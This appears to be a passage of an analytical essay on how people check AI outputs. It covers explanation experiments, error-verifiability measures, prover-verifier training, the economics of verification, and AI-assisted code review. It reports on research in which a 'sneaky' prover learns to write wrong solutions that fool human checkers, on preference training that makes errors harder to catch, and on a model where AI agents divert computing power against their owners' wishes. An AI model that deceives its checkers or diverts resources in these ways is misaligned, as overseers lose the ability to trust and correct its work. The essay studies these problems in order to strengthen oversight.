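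Their main example is a maze. The AI says whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the person makes the final decision. If the AI says only "yes", the person has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person has a certificate to check. They can follow the line, accept the answer if the line never crosses a wall, and solve the maze from scratch only if it does.

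With explanations of this kind, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone accepts its correct answers and classifies the other images herself, so the two together reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82%. (This assumes that the AI is no more likely to be right about the images she finds easy. If it were right only about those, she would gain nothing.)

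Most of the explanations that researchers have tested list the features of a case, or highlight the words in a text, that most influenced the AI's prediction. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Even if the highlights show exactly what influenced the AI, the reader still has to read the whole review to check the classification. If the question is where Einstein was born, though, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm is enough to check the answer.

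Fok and Weld therefore think that for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to the AI's reasoning. A path that another program drew afterwards would work just as well.

If an AI draws a path through a maze, a person can confirm that the maze has a solution by checking that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A path that hits a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution, because another path might exist. A different explanation would let people check that answer too. If there is no path, an unbroken line of wall separates the entrance from the exit, and the AI could highlight that line instead.

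They also consider a harder question, which of three exits is closest. They think drawing a path to the recommended exit should not help, but drawing the shortest path to each of the three should. The second prediction seems doubtful. A person can compare the lengths of the three lines but can't see whether each line is the shortest way to its exit, so an AI that drew a detour to the nearest exit would mislead that person.

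### Twenty-nine results, classified by the theory's authors

Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from 25 papers.

| | Team beat both the person and the AI | Team did not | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation enables verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not | 0 | 21 | 3 |

In the three unclear cases the team beat both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The five successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could interact with the model.

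If Fok and Weld had picked five of the 29 entries at random, the chance of picking exactly the five clear successes would have been 1 in 118,755, so luck doesn't explain the pattern. But they decided for themselves which explanations enable verification, and the papers they were classifying already reported the results. In two of the studies, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written arguments. Fok and Weld class the one that failed as not enabling verification and the one that succeeded, in which people could interact with the model, as enabling it. The interaction may well have made the answers checkable, but it is easy to make that distinction once you know how the studies came out. The classification would be more convincing if people who hadn't seen the results had done it.

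The table also doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task. Of the 24 entries in the second row, 18 used lists of features or highlighted words, while none of the five successes did. Many of the 24 also involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, that nobody can verify at the time, whatever the explanation. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only the explanation.

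The theory may also be close to a definition. Fok and Weld define verifying an answer as determining whether it is correct, and of course someone who can do that easily will make better decisions. They admit that the theory "may appear self-evident". I think its substance is the claim that the usual explanations, however faithful or readable, hardly ever let people verify an answer. Fok and Weld do recognize exceptions. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis, although the patient could still have cancer.

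### Measuring whether a justification helps

Researchers can measure what people do with explanations instead of classifying the explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called *error verifiability* (v_bal). A rater sees a question and a model's answer and judges whether the answer is right. The same rater or another then judges the answer with the model's justification as well. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first judgement was correct. For each group, Zhu and colleagues calculate the share of judgements made with the justification that are correct, and v_bal is the unweighted average of the four shares.

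Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right.

| Answer | Judgement without the justification | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | correct | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Right | mistaken | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | correct | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | mistaken | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

Here v_bal is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.6. This is a poor score, because a rater who accepted everything would have a v_bal of (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and make 90 correct judgements. With the justifications, the rater catches only three of the ten wrong answers, down from five without them. The justifications still look helpful if we count only the total number of correct judgements, which rises from 85 to 91.

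Zhu and colleagues tested this on 19 undergraduates who had passed a test in mathematics and English. The study used 40 answers to competition problems, ten from each cell. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight others without. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each condition had 152 judgements, so the difference is about four judgements. It is a little surprising that the justifications didn't help, but a difference this small is not evidence that they do harm. The students had to show that they could find errors in a model's justifications before joining the study, so ordinary users might do worse.

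Everything else in *Justified or Just Convincing?* relies on three small language models as raters. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues chose the settings that came closest to the students' ratings. Under these settings, the models could reason before judging an answer alone but had to judge one with a justification immediately. The scores therefore reflect fairly hasty judgments of justified answers, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.8% when the models could reason about those answers too.

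### More accurate models and harder errors

Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant by first training it on examples of good answers and then, in *preference training*, rewarding it for answers that people or other models prefer. Zhu and colleagues followed two models with 7–8 billion parameters, Tulu3.1 and OLMo2, through these stages on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, preference training raised Tulu's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.2%. But of the wrong answers that raters accepted when they saw no justification, the share they caught when shown one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%.

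The full results are more mixed than the discussion of them. On the other three benchmarks, v_bal rose with preference training for both models. But raters caught fewer errors in most cases, with 14 of the 16 scores for wrong answers falling, while all eight scores for right answers that raters had first rejected rose. Preference training therefore seems to have made raters readier to accept any answer, right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues suspect that it makes the justifications for wrong answers more fluent. They also describe v_bal as stagnant over the whole of training, but in their own tables it rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the raw model and the finished one in all eight comparisons.

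Among seven models from different developers, the more accurate ones tended to have lower v_bal scores. On GSM8K, OLMo2 was right 75.4% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.76, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time and had a v_bal of 0.57. When shown a justification, raters caught 47% of the OLMo2 errors they had missed without one, but only 7% of DeepSeek-V3's.

The trend does not establish that better models write more deceptive justifications. A model that gets 96% of the questions right fails mainly on the hard ones, where anyone would struggle to find the mistake. Some of its "errors" may be mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, in which case the rater is right to accept the answer. Because v_bal gives the four cells equal weight, half of DeepSeek-V3's score on the competition problems comes from the 1.5% of its answers that were wrong. The trend also has exceptions, such as Llama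 4 Maverick, which was right 90.3% of the time on those problems and had the highest v_bal of the seven models, 0.83. It is safer to conclude that a model's accuracy and the checkability of its answers can differ, so testing for one reveals little about the other.

### What made justifications easier to check

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, more formal language and simpler language each lowered v_bal on GSM8K for all three models tested. Making a model's least confident answers sound less certain helped very little, mainly because the models' confidence often did not indicate which answers were wrong.

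Adding information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with several other attempts at the same problem and marked where they disagreed. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 for every model on both mathematical benchmarks. For factual questions, where this method did not work reliably, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge each claim, and they inserted a note wherever it found a mistake. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

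This fits Fok and Weld's theory, but the second method is not quite verification. A reader who rejects an answer because of a note from Claude is trusting one model's judgement of another without checking the claim. That may be sensible if Claude is the more reliable model, but the reader would need some way of knowing that.

There is also evidence that presentation matters. In a 2026 experiment by Runtao Zhou and others, cited by Zhu and colleagues, people found more errors when the reasoning came in an interactive format. Zhu's own tests of rewritten text used language models as raters, and they may not benefit from a clear layout as people do.

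### Passages, sources and written explanations

Most experiments on AI advice measure *overreliance* by how often people accept wrong answers. Fok and Weld object that this makes the label depend on luck. Someone who is right 60% of the time is reasonable to defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. They would rather measure whether people defer when the AI is more likely than they are to be right. The objection matters less for three experiments from 2026, in which the AI was wrong 30% or 50% of the time, often enough that people had good reason to check.

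Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of them wrong. One group of 54 could open the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to a standard search formula. The last group saw only an explanation by a language model.

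| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Judgements correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column, the share f of wrong answers that people accept, can be calculated from the two before it. Right answers that people accept add equally to both of those columns. Wrong answers, which make up 0.3 of the total, add 0.3f to the acceptances and 0.3(1 − f) to the correct judgements. Acceptances minus correct judgements is therefore 0.6f − 0.3. For the third group this difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so f is about 0.6.

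Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made very different errors. People with an explanation accepted almost every right answer and more than half of the wrong ones. People with passages were less likely to accept either. With the earlier stakes of 100 gained or 500 lost, these rates yield about 24 per answer with the article, 30 with the passages and −21 with the explanations, before counting anyone's time. A receiver who could not check would decline every answer and get 0, which is better than the result with explanations. If a mistake lost only 100, all three would yield between 51 and 56, and accepting everything would yield 40.

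However, the experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants were therefore usually reading a defence of the answer that they believed was an impartial check, without the article to compare it with. The effect was also concentrated in answers that summarised or listed several things. For short answers such as a location, accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

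In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each looked at eight claims of the kind that fact-checking websites examine. An AI had judged each claim true or false, and was wrong in half of the cases. Participants could open two documents the AI had used with one click. Some also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, others saw an explanation of why it was more or less certain, and a control group saw only the verdict and a percentage. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

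| Explanation | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

People who had an explanation apparently decided no worse than the control group, and the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. The explanations did lead people to read less. Of those who had one, 55–57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of the control group.

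One experiment found that explanations greatly increased the acceptance of wrong answers, and the other found no clear effect. The most likely reason is that the first gave people an explanation instead of the evidence, while the second gave them both. People in the second experiment could catch an explanation that misdescribed a document, and some said they had. They could also answer "do more research" instead of judging the answer right or wrong. Warren and colleagues credit the evidence with preventing overreliance, but they had no group without evidence, so their experiment can't show this. Testing it would take a single experiment that varied both the evidence and the explanation. Even when people could open the evidence with a click, they used more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

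Evidence can also convince people for bad reasons. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was trustworthy.

Evidence helps only if people look at it. About two-thirds of Warren's participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier experiment cited in that study, where the sources were links to outside pages, people clicked on at least one only 22–28% of the time. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them, with a web search button beside it, and recorded which pages people visited. People still relied too much on the chatbot. Whether they checked depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots and much less on the answer. Some checked every time and others never did.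 People were also more likely to agree with a wrong answer when the chatbot wrote in a warm style with emojis.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted a second AI system were more likely to be right, while people who used ordinary web search were not. This is probably largely because the researchers had picked the chatbot's wrong answers from the misleading answers that were most common in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm the mistake. When asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot sometimes wrongly answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. The correct answer is a tigress from Champawat, in India. A careful reader could reject the mosquito without searching, because *Anopheles* is a genus and not an individual animal.

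In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review earlier work and find a similar pattern. Sources and visible inconsistencies tend to make people rely less on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They interpret this to mean that a source makes checking easier, while an explanation may only make the answer feel complete. General warnings have weak and mixed effects. For example, medical students who saw the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice as much as students who did not. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising.

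Blanchard and colleagues also point out that all 18 studies in their table examine whether people relied on the AI, but only six examine whether they verified anything. In the other twelve, people who rejected a wrong answer may have checked it or may simply have been suspicious. Irons's experiment shows why this matters. The passages group rejected more wrong answers than the group with the full article, but it also rejected more right ones, about 16% compared with 9% by the same calculation as before.

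### Training a model to write checkable solutions

If ordinary training can make errors harder to catch, developers might instead reward a model for solutions that are easy to check. In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues proposed a way to do this called the *prover-verifier game*, whose roles come from interactive proofs. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using grade-school math problems with known answers.

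1. A large model, the prover, receives a problem and one of two roles, "helpful" or "sneaky".
2. In the helpful role it tries to write a correct solution, and in the sneaky role a wrong solution that looks correct.
3. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right.
4. The prover earns a reward when the verifier gives a high score to a solution that fits its role.
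5. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, whose correctness is known, and learns to spot the latest tricks.

The sneaky role exists because a helpful prover might otherwise learn a style that the verifier rates highly whether or not the solution is right. The verifier is small because a strong one could work out the answer itself and wouldn't need a clear solution. Its weakness is meant to represent the limits of a human reader.

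The benefits of the training carried over fairly well to people who had taken no part in it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the method also produces a model skilled at deceiving people. By contrast, when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

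The model trained in the game to write checkable answers gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*. The result dates from 2024 and comes from problems that current models find easy (in Zhu's tests, Qwen3 solved 97.8% of the GSM8K problems), so the size of the tax today is unknown. The method also needs training problems with known answers, so it is unclear whether a model would still write clearly on questions where nobody knows the answer.

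In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day changed the prover-verifier game so that the verifier exchanges several messages with one or more provers instead of reading a single solution. They tested such protocols on a small problem about graphs and on finding bugs in code. Asking questions gives a weak verifier more power, as it does in the sum-check protocol, but a trained verifier lacks that protocol's guarantee and can still be fooled.

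Yegon Kim and Juho Lee try to avoid the legibility tax in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They train one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, so it does not have to give up accuracy for clarity. They train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. The translator must not hide the solver's mistakes by repairing them, as the chatbot did when it turned a faulty proof into valid Lean code. It has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, and write it up so that the verifier can detect that it is wrong.

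## When checking costs more than producing

Checking a solution takes somebody's time, even if the solution was written to be easy to check. That mattered little for RSA-260, where finding the factors cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and checking them cost next to nothing. But checking a language model's output often takes longer than producing it. A model can write a long program in minutes, and a programmer may need days to find out whether it works as intended.

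### What one correct output costs

Suppose each candidate output costs g to generate and v to check, and a share p of the candidates are correct. If the check is perfect and the receiver keeps going until a candidate passes, they need 1/p candidates on average. One correct output therefore costs

(g + v)/p.

When v is much larger than g, making generation cheaper hardly helps.

| Change | g | v | p | Cost of one correct output |
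|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 22 |
| Generation 100 times cheaper | 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 | about 20 |
| Checking half as expensive | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| More candidates correct | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | about 12 |
| Generation 100 times cheaper, fewer candidates correct | 0.01 | 10 | 0.25 | about 40 |

In the last row, the receiver switches to a source that is almost free but right half as often, and spends nearly twice as much because they have to check twice as many candidates.

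A second problem is that when correct outputs are rare enough, even a check that accepts only a small fraction of the wrong ones will pass more wrong outputs than right ones. The oracle that wrongly passed 1% of the bad spaceship designs is an example.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, keeps whatever its verifier accepts and retrains on the results. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new valid ones become rarer, so an error rate that was harmless at the start eventually admits more false results than new true ones. They call this a contamination trap. The number of candidates needed can also grow faster than the number of discoveries. If the chances of hitting on different discoveries fall off as a power law with exponent α greater than 1, finding D of them takes a number of candidates proportional to D^α. With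 α = 2, twice as many discoveries take four times as many candidates, all of which need checking. These are theorems about an idealised loop, not measurements, but the first needs only simple arithmetic and seems hard to escape.

### Wentworth and Christiano

People disagree about how often v is larger than g. They often generalise from problems like factoring to the claim that verification is easier than generation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, relies on something like this claim when he argues that people could delegate research to AI systems and check the results. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks the claim is false in general.

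One of his counterexamples concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it halts. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is quick, but someone given only the product may have to factor it to find out whether it has exactly two prime factors. Checking is harder in both examples because the verifier has to handle whatever arrives, while the producer can choose cases they understand.

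Christiano replied that this doesn't make delegation harder. Checking that a pile of sand 6.000001 inches tall is over six inches would take very precise instruments, but whoever asked for it could just ask for a taller pile. If nobody can tell whether a program will halt, the receiver can send it back and ask for a simpler one. And whoever multiplied the primes can hand them over along with the product. Wentworth's counterexamples therefore show that an output without a certificate can be harder to check than to make. They don't show this for a receiver who can refuse anything that comes without a certificate, although such a receiver will also refuse some correct outputs.

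Wentworth answered that the real difficulty comes from sources that are trying to fool the verifier. They then argued about security holes in software. Christiano noted that a hole may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so one AI system could search another's code and people would only have to confirm what it reported. Another participant objected that confirming reported holes never shows that none are left. This is a good objection. As with three-colouring, there is a short certificate when a hole exists, but usually none when there is no hole.

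Christiano asked for an example of a hole that people could not recognise even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth said that he would not expect to notice such holes if they existed, so the lack of examples is weak evidence against them. That is true, but it also means he has no evidence that they are common.

Wentworth (2024) also argues from everyday goods in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He claims that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find flaws that he had never noticed and that would have been worth paying to fix. A desk, for example, may hold a screen at an angle that slowly gives its owner a sore neck. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have no reason to remove them. He expects the same problem with research that people delegate to AI systems.

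He adds cases where checking seems to fail altogether. He could not write a test for which refrigerator best serves his long-term values, because he doesn't know those values well enough. If 100 workers each make one part of a product and the product fails, a worker may never learn whether their part was at fault. A contractor's program might have a formal proof of correctness, but writing the specification could take as much work as writing the program.

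Several readers replied that the argument has the wrong target. Someone who can't build a refrigerator can still tell that one keeps food cold, and is better off with a flawed refrigerator than with none. One commenter, who said he shared Christiano's view on this, added that the flaws would matter only if building a better product from scratch were easier than noticing the flaws. Another denied that Christiano thinks checking is easy in general, and gave hiring as something Christiano considers hard to check.

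If Wentworth is right about the household examples, they show that checking is often not easy. Christiano needs only the weaker claim that checking is easier than producing, and both can be true. A check that costs 1,000 is expensive, but cheap next to a product that costs 100,000 to develop. Wentworth also replies that people will receive only the properties they can check, and that with powerful AI systems a single unchecked property could be fatal. How much that should worry a receiver depends on the size of the loss from an undetected flaw, not on whether v is larger or smaller than g.

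Refrigerator factories also make thousands of copies of the same model, so one laboratory can test it for every buyer at a tiny cost per refrigerator. Many AI outputs lack this advantage. When someone asks a question about their own contract, the answer is for them alone, and they bear the whole burden of checking it.

### Markets for quality that buyers can't check

Economists have studied Wentworth's explanation for bad desks since George Akerlof published *The Market for "Lemons"* in 1970. Akerlof's example was the used car market, where sellers know more about the cars than buyers do.

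Software security audits are another example. Suppose a careful audit costs 70 to carry out and is worth 100 to the customer, while a superficial one costs 10 and is worth 20. The customer can't tell them apart. If half the audits on offer are careful, an audit is worth 60 on average, so nobody will pay more than 60. At that price careful auditors lose money and leave the market. Customers soon realise that only superficial audits remain and pay no more than 20. Careful audits are no longer sold, even though both sides would gain from trading them at 85. The market for careful audits survives only if at least five-eighths of the audits are careful, because only then is an average audit worth at least the 70 that a careful one costs.

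The buyer of a used car eventually discovers its defects. With *credence goods*, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973, the buyer may not learn the quality even afterwards. A patient who recovers after an operation doesn't know whether they would have recovered without it. The seller is often also the expert who diagnoses the problem, so they can do too little, do too much or charge for work they never did. Much AI advice on medical, legal or business questions seems to be a credence good.

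Warranties can replace checking in some of these markets. Suppose an auditor promises to pay 200 if an attacker gets in through a hole the audit missed, which happens after 5% of careful audits and 60% of superficial ones. The promise costs a careful auditor 10 on average and a superficial one 120. At a price of 90, the careful auditor earns 10 per audit and the superficial one loses 40. The customer can then rely on an audit without understanding it, because only careful auditors can afford to offer the warranty.

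But a warranty only postpones the check. Someone still has to establish that the output failed and that the seller was at fault. This is impossible in the patient's case and may be impossible for the product with 100 parts. The seller also has to be able to pay.

Reputation has the same limits. Suppose an auditor charges 80 for an audit, makes a profit of 10 when the work is careful, and can save 60 by secretly doing it superficially. If customers who find out never return, the auditor loses the profit on each future careful audit. When discovery is certain, the prospect of more than six future sales is enough to keep the auditor honest. When customers discover only one bad audit in ten, the auditor must expect more than 60 future sales.

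*The Economics of Credence Goods*, a 2011 paper by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, tested these remedies in a laboratory market for credence goods with 936 participants. In some versions, sellers were liable for providing too little. In others, buyers could verify which service they had received, but not which one they had needed. Either rule should in theory have made the market efficient, but liability made a great difference and verifiability a small one at best. Letting sellers build reputations also had little effect. The results count against treating any increase in checkability as valuable, because buyers gained little from being able to check what the seller had done when they couldn't check whether it was the right thing to do.

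Liability may also determine who does a piece of work. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that when an output is cheap to check and responsibility for it is easy to transfer, firms can buy it from whichever AI system offers it. When checking is expensive or responsibility can't be transferred, the firm that answers for the output will keep control of the evidence, the review and the final signature. A company might therefore sell a component that any AI agent can call to extract data from documents, but keep signing audits in-house. The paper illustrates the theory with cases from law, medicine and procurement but doesn't test it.

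### A model of scarce verification

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, every task has two costs.

The *cost to automate* a task falls as computing power grows. In the model, tasks are numbered from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty, and automating task i costs i/K, where K is the amount of effective computing power. A firm automates the task when this cost is less than the human wage w.

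The *cost to verify* is w × t/S. t is the time it takes to find out whether an output is good, which is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches and years for an investment in a start-up. S is the verifier's experience, which lets them predict a result instead of waiting for it. People verify a task when this cost is below B, the most that anyone will pay for the check.

The two thresholds divide work into four regimes. The percentages below are an example in which machines can cheaply do half of all tasks, people can afford to verify 40%, and the two properties are independent.

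| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone (20%) | Runaway risk zone (30%) |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone (20%) | Pure tacit zone (30%) |

If computing power doubles, machines can do every task cheaply. The safe zone grows to 40% of tasks and the runaway risk zone to 60%, because verification has not become cheaper.

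Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become more expensive because automation takes away the routine work through which juniors used to gain experience. In the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the total time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If routine work halves and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost of each check doubles. They call this the missing junior loop. Experts also speed up their own replacement, since every correction they make can become training data.

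The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that machines can cheaply do minus the share that people can affordably verify. In the table it is 50% − 40%, or 10 percentage points. This understates the danger, because 30% of tasks are in the runaway risk zone, where they are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. If machines could cheaply do only 30% of tasks, the gap would be negative, and under the model's equation AI systems would not drift away from what people want. Yet 18% of tasks would still be in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative while such tasks exist, and use it as a rough gauge for an economy in which automation is far ahead of verification.

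The model implies that once a task is easy to measure, machines can learn to do it and buyers can tell good work from bad. Sellers then have to compete on price, which falls towards the cost of the computation. If a tested program saves a firm 1,000 and costs 2 to generate and test, its price will be close to 2 once enough suppliers compete. Meanwhile, people who can judge work that machines can't measure become scarce, and their pay rises.

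So a low price doesn't show that checkability is worth little to the receiver, since valuable things like water can also be cheap. Catalini and colleagues also predict that a credible record of how an output came about will raise its price. Both predictions can hold, because a contract whose origin a buyer can confirm may sell for more than a similar one without that record, even while whole categories of checkable work become cheap.

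They propose making firms pay for the damage their unchecked work does. Suppose a check costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 40. A firm that bears only a fifth of the loss would spend 10 to save 8, so it doesn't check. If it bore the full loss, it would save 40 and so would choose to check. They predict that AI companies will then compete on how well they can insure their outputs, in effect selling a warranty.

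### Assumptions and objections

The model's conclusions are pessimistic partly because it counts only verified machine work as production. An unverified output contributes nothing, even if it is correct, which is the strongest version of the thesis about verifiability. In the earlier decision model, by contrast, a receiver can gain a good deal from unchecked answers if the source is reliable enough for the stakes.

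Catalini and colleagues also reclassify a check as ordinary machine work once a machine can do it, as with a test that a program runs automatically. Human verification then covers, by definition, only what machines can't yet check, so it predictably stays scarce. That scarcity doesn't show that checking as a whole is becoming harder to get.

The effect of experience on the cost of checking is also uncertain. In the basic model, where the wage is fixed, more experience makes checking cheaper. In an extension, wages rise more than proportionally with experience, so under the same formula a more experienced verifier costs more per check. Losing experience would then make checks cheaper, the opposite of what the missing junior loop predicts.

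The most important objection is that AI may make checking cheaper too. Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion, arguing that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI system that did the work. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong. If a checker misses a fifth of the errors, 2% of all outputs are wrong but accepted. If it misses four-fifths because it makes the same mistakes, the figure is 8%. The worry is reasonable, but the size of the effect is an assumption in their model, and it must vary with the kind of checker. A second copy of the same language model may share nearly all of its blind spots about mathematics, while Lean's kernel doesn't share them.

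Even a fallible AI checker can save money by filtering what people have to check. In the earlier example, where g = 0.01, v = 10 and p = 0.5, one correct output costs about 20. If an AI checker costs 0.1 per candidate, catches 90% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one, only 55 of every 100 candidates reach the human verifier, and the cost of a correct output falls to about 11. It can't fall below 10 unless the receiver makes the human check quicker or lets some outputs through without one.

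More checking may not be better for everyone, either. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy where firms' AI agents divert computing power to tasks their owners don't want, and owners can pay for verification to discourage this. If all firms spend more on verification, more computing power goes into useful work, which raises demand for labour and so wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which weakens the agents' incentive to do it and partly undoes the benefit. Pinter therefore finds that extra spending on verification need not raise welfare, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. Verification in this model controls agents rather than checking individual outputs, so the result bears more on Catalini's policy advice than on the cost of a check.

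### Code review when output doubles

Software companies are a good place to test these ideas because they keep records of both writing and checking code. A programmer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before merging it into the product.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

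Some of this raw increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is 1.46 times. Two stricter methods give an average effect of only 14–18%, with weak or no statistical significance, although He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

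| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

If the shares and the volumes have the same starting point, there were later 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start. The number with some human review rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with none rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

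This is the best evidence here that careful human checking is hard to scale, but that difficulty didn't stop production. If review had been a strict bottleneck, unreviewed changes would have piled up. Instead, the company merged most of them after a lighter check. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which is fair given the growth in volume, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

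It is harder to tell whether the lighter checks did any harm. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence against hidden faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverses the change that caused it. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests in general (2.6 times compared with 1.8), and without records of individual bugs, nobody can tell whether the fixes corrected old mistakes or new ones.

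The company was also spending more money to generate code. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or to roughly $19 per pull request. The developer's own time per change presumably fell, but the study didn't measure it. The company gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools and may not be typical.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests by AI agents merged faster on average than human ones, but for four of the five agents they also drew more comments. These findings may be consistent, since a few long discussions can raise the average number of comments even when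 most changes get none. Changes that agents submit may also differ from those that people write with AI help.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it probably reflects who submits AI-written code more than how reviewers treat it. Human comments per thousand lines fell by about half from early 2024, but they also fell for code without visible AI involvement.

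There is less evidence on whether AI reviewers reduce the work of human reviewers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* looks at pull requests that GitHub's Copilot reviewed.

That 2026 study found that bot-written changes with a Copilot review were 21.5% less likely to merge at any given time than those without one, while other changes were about 4% more likely to merge if they had a Copilot review. The bots' changes may simply have been worse. The difference doesn't show how much human time the AI reviews saved.

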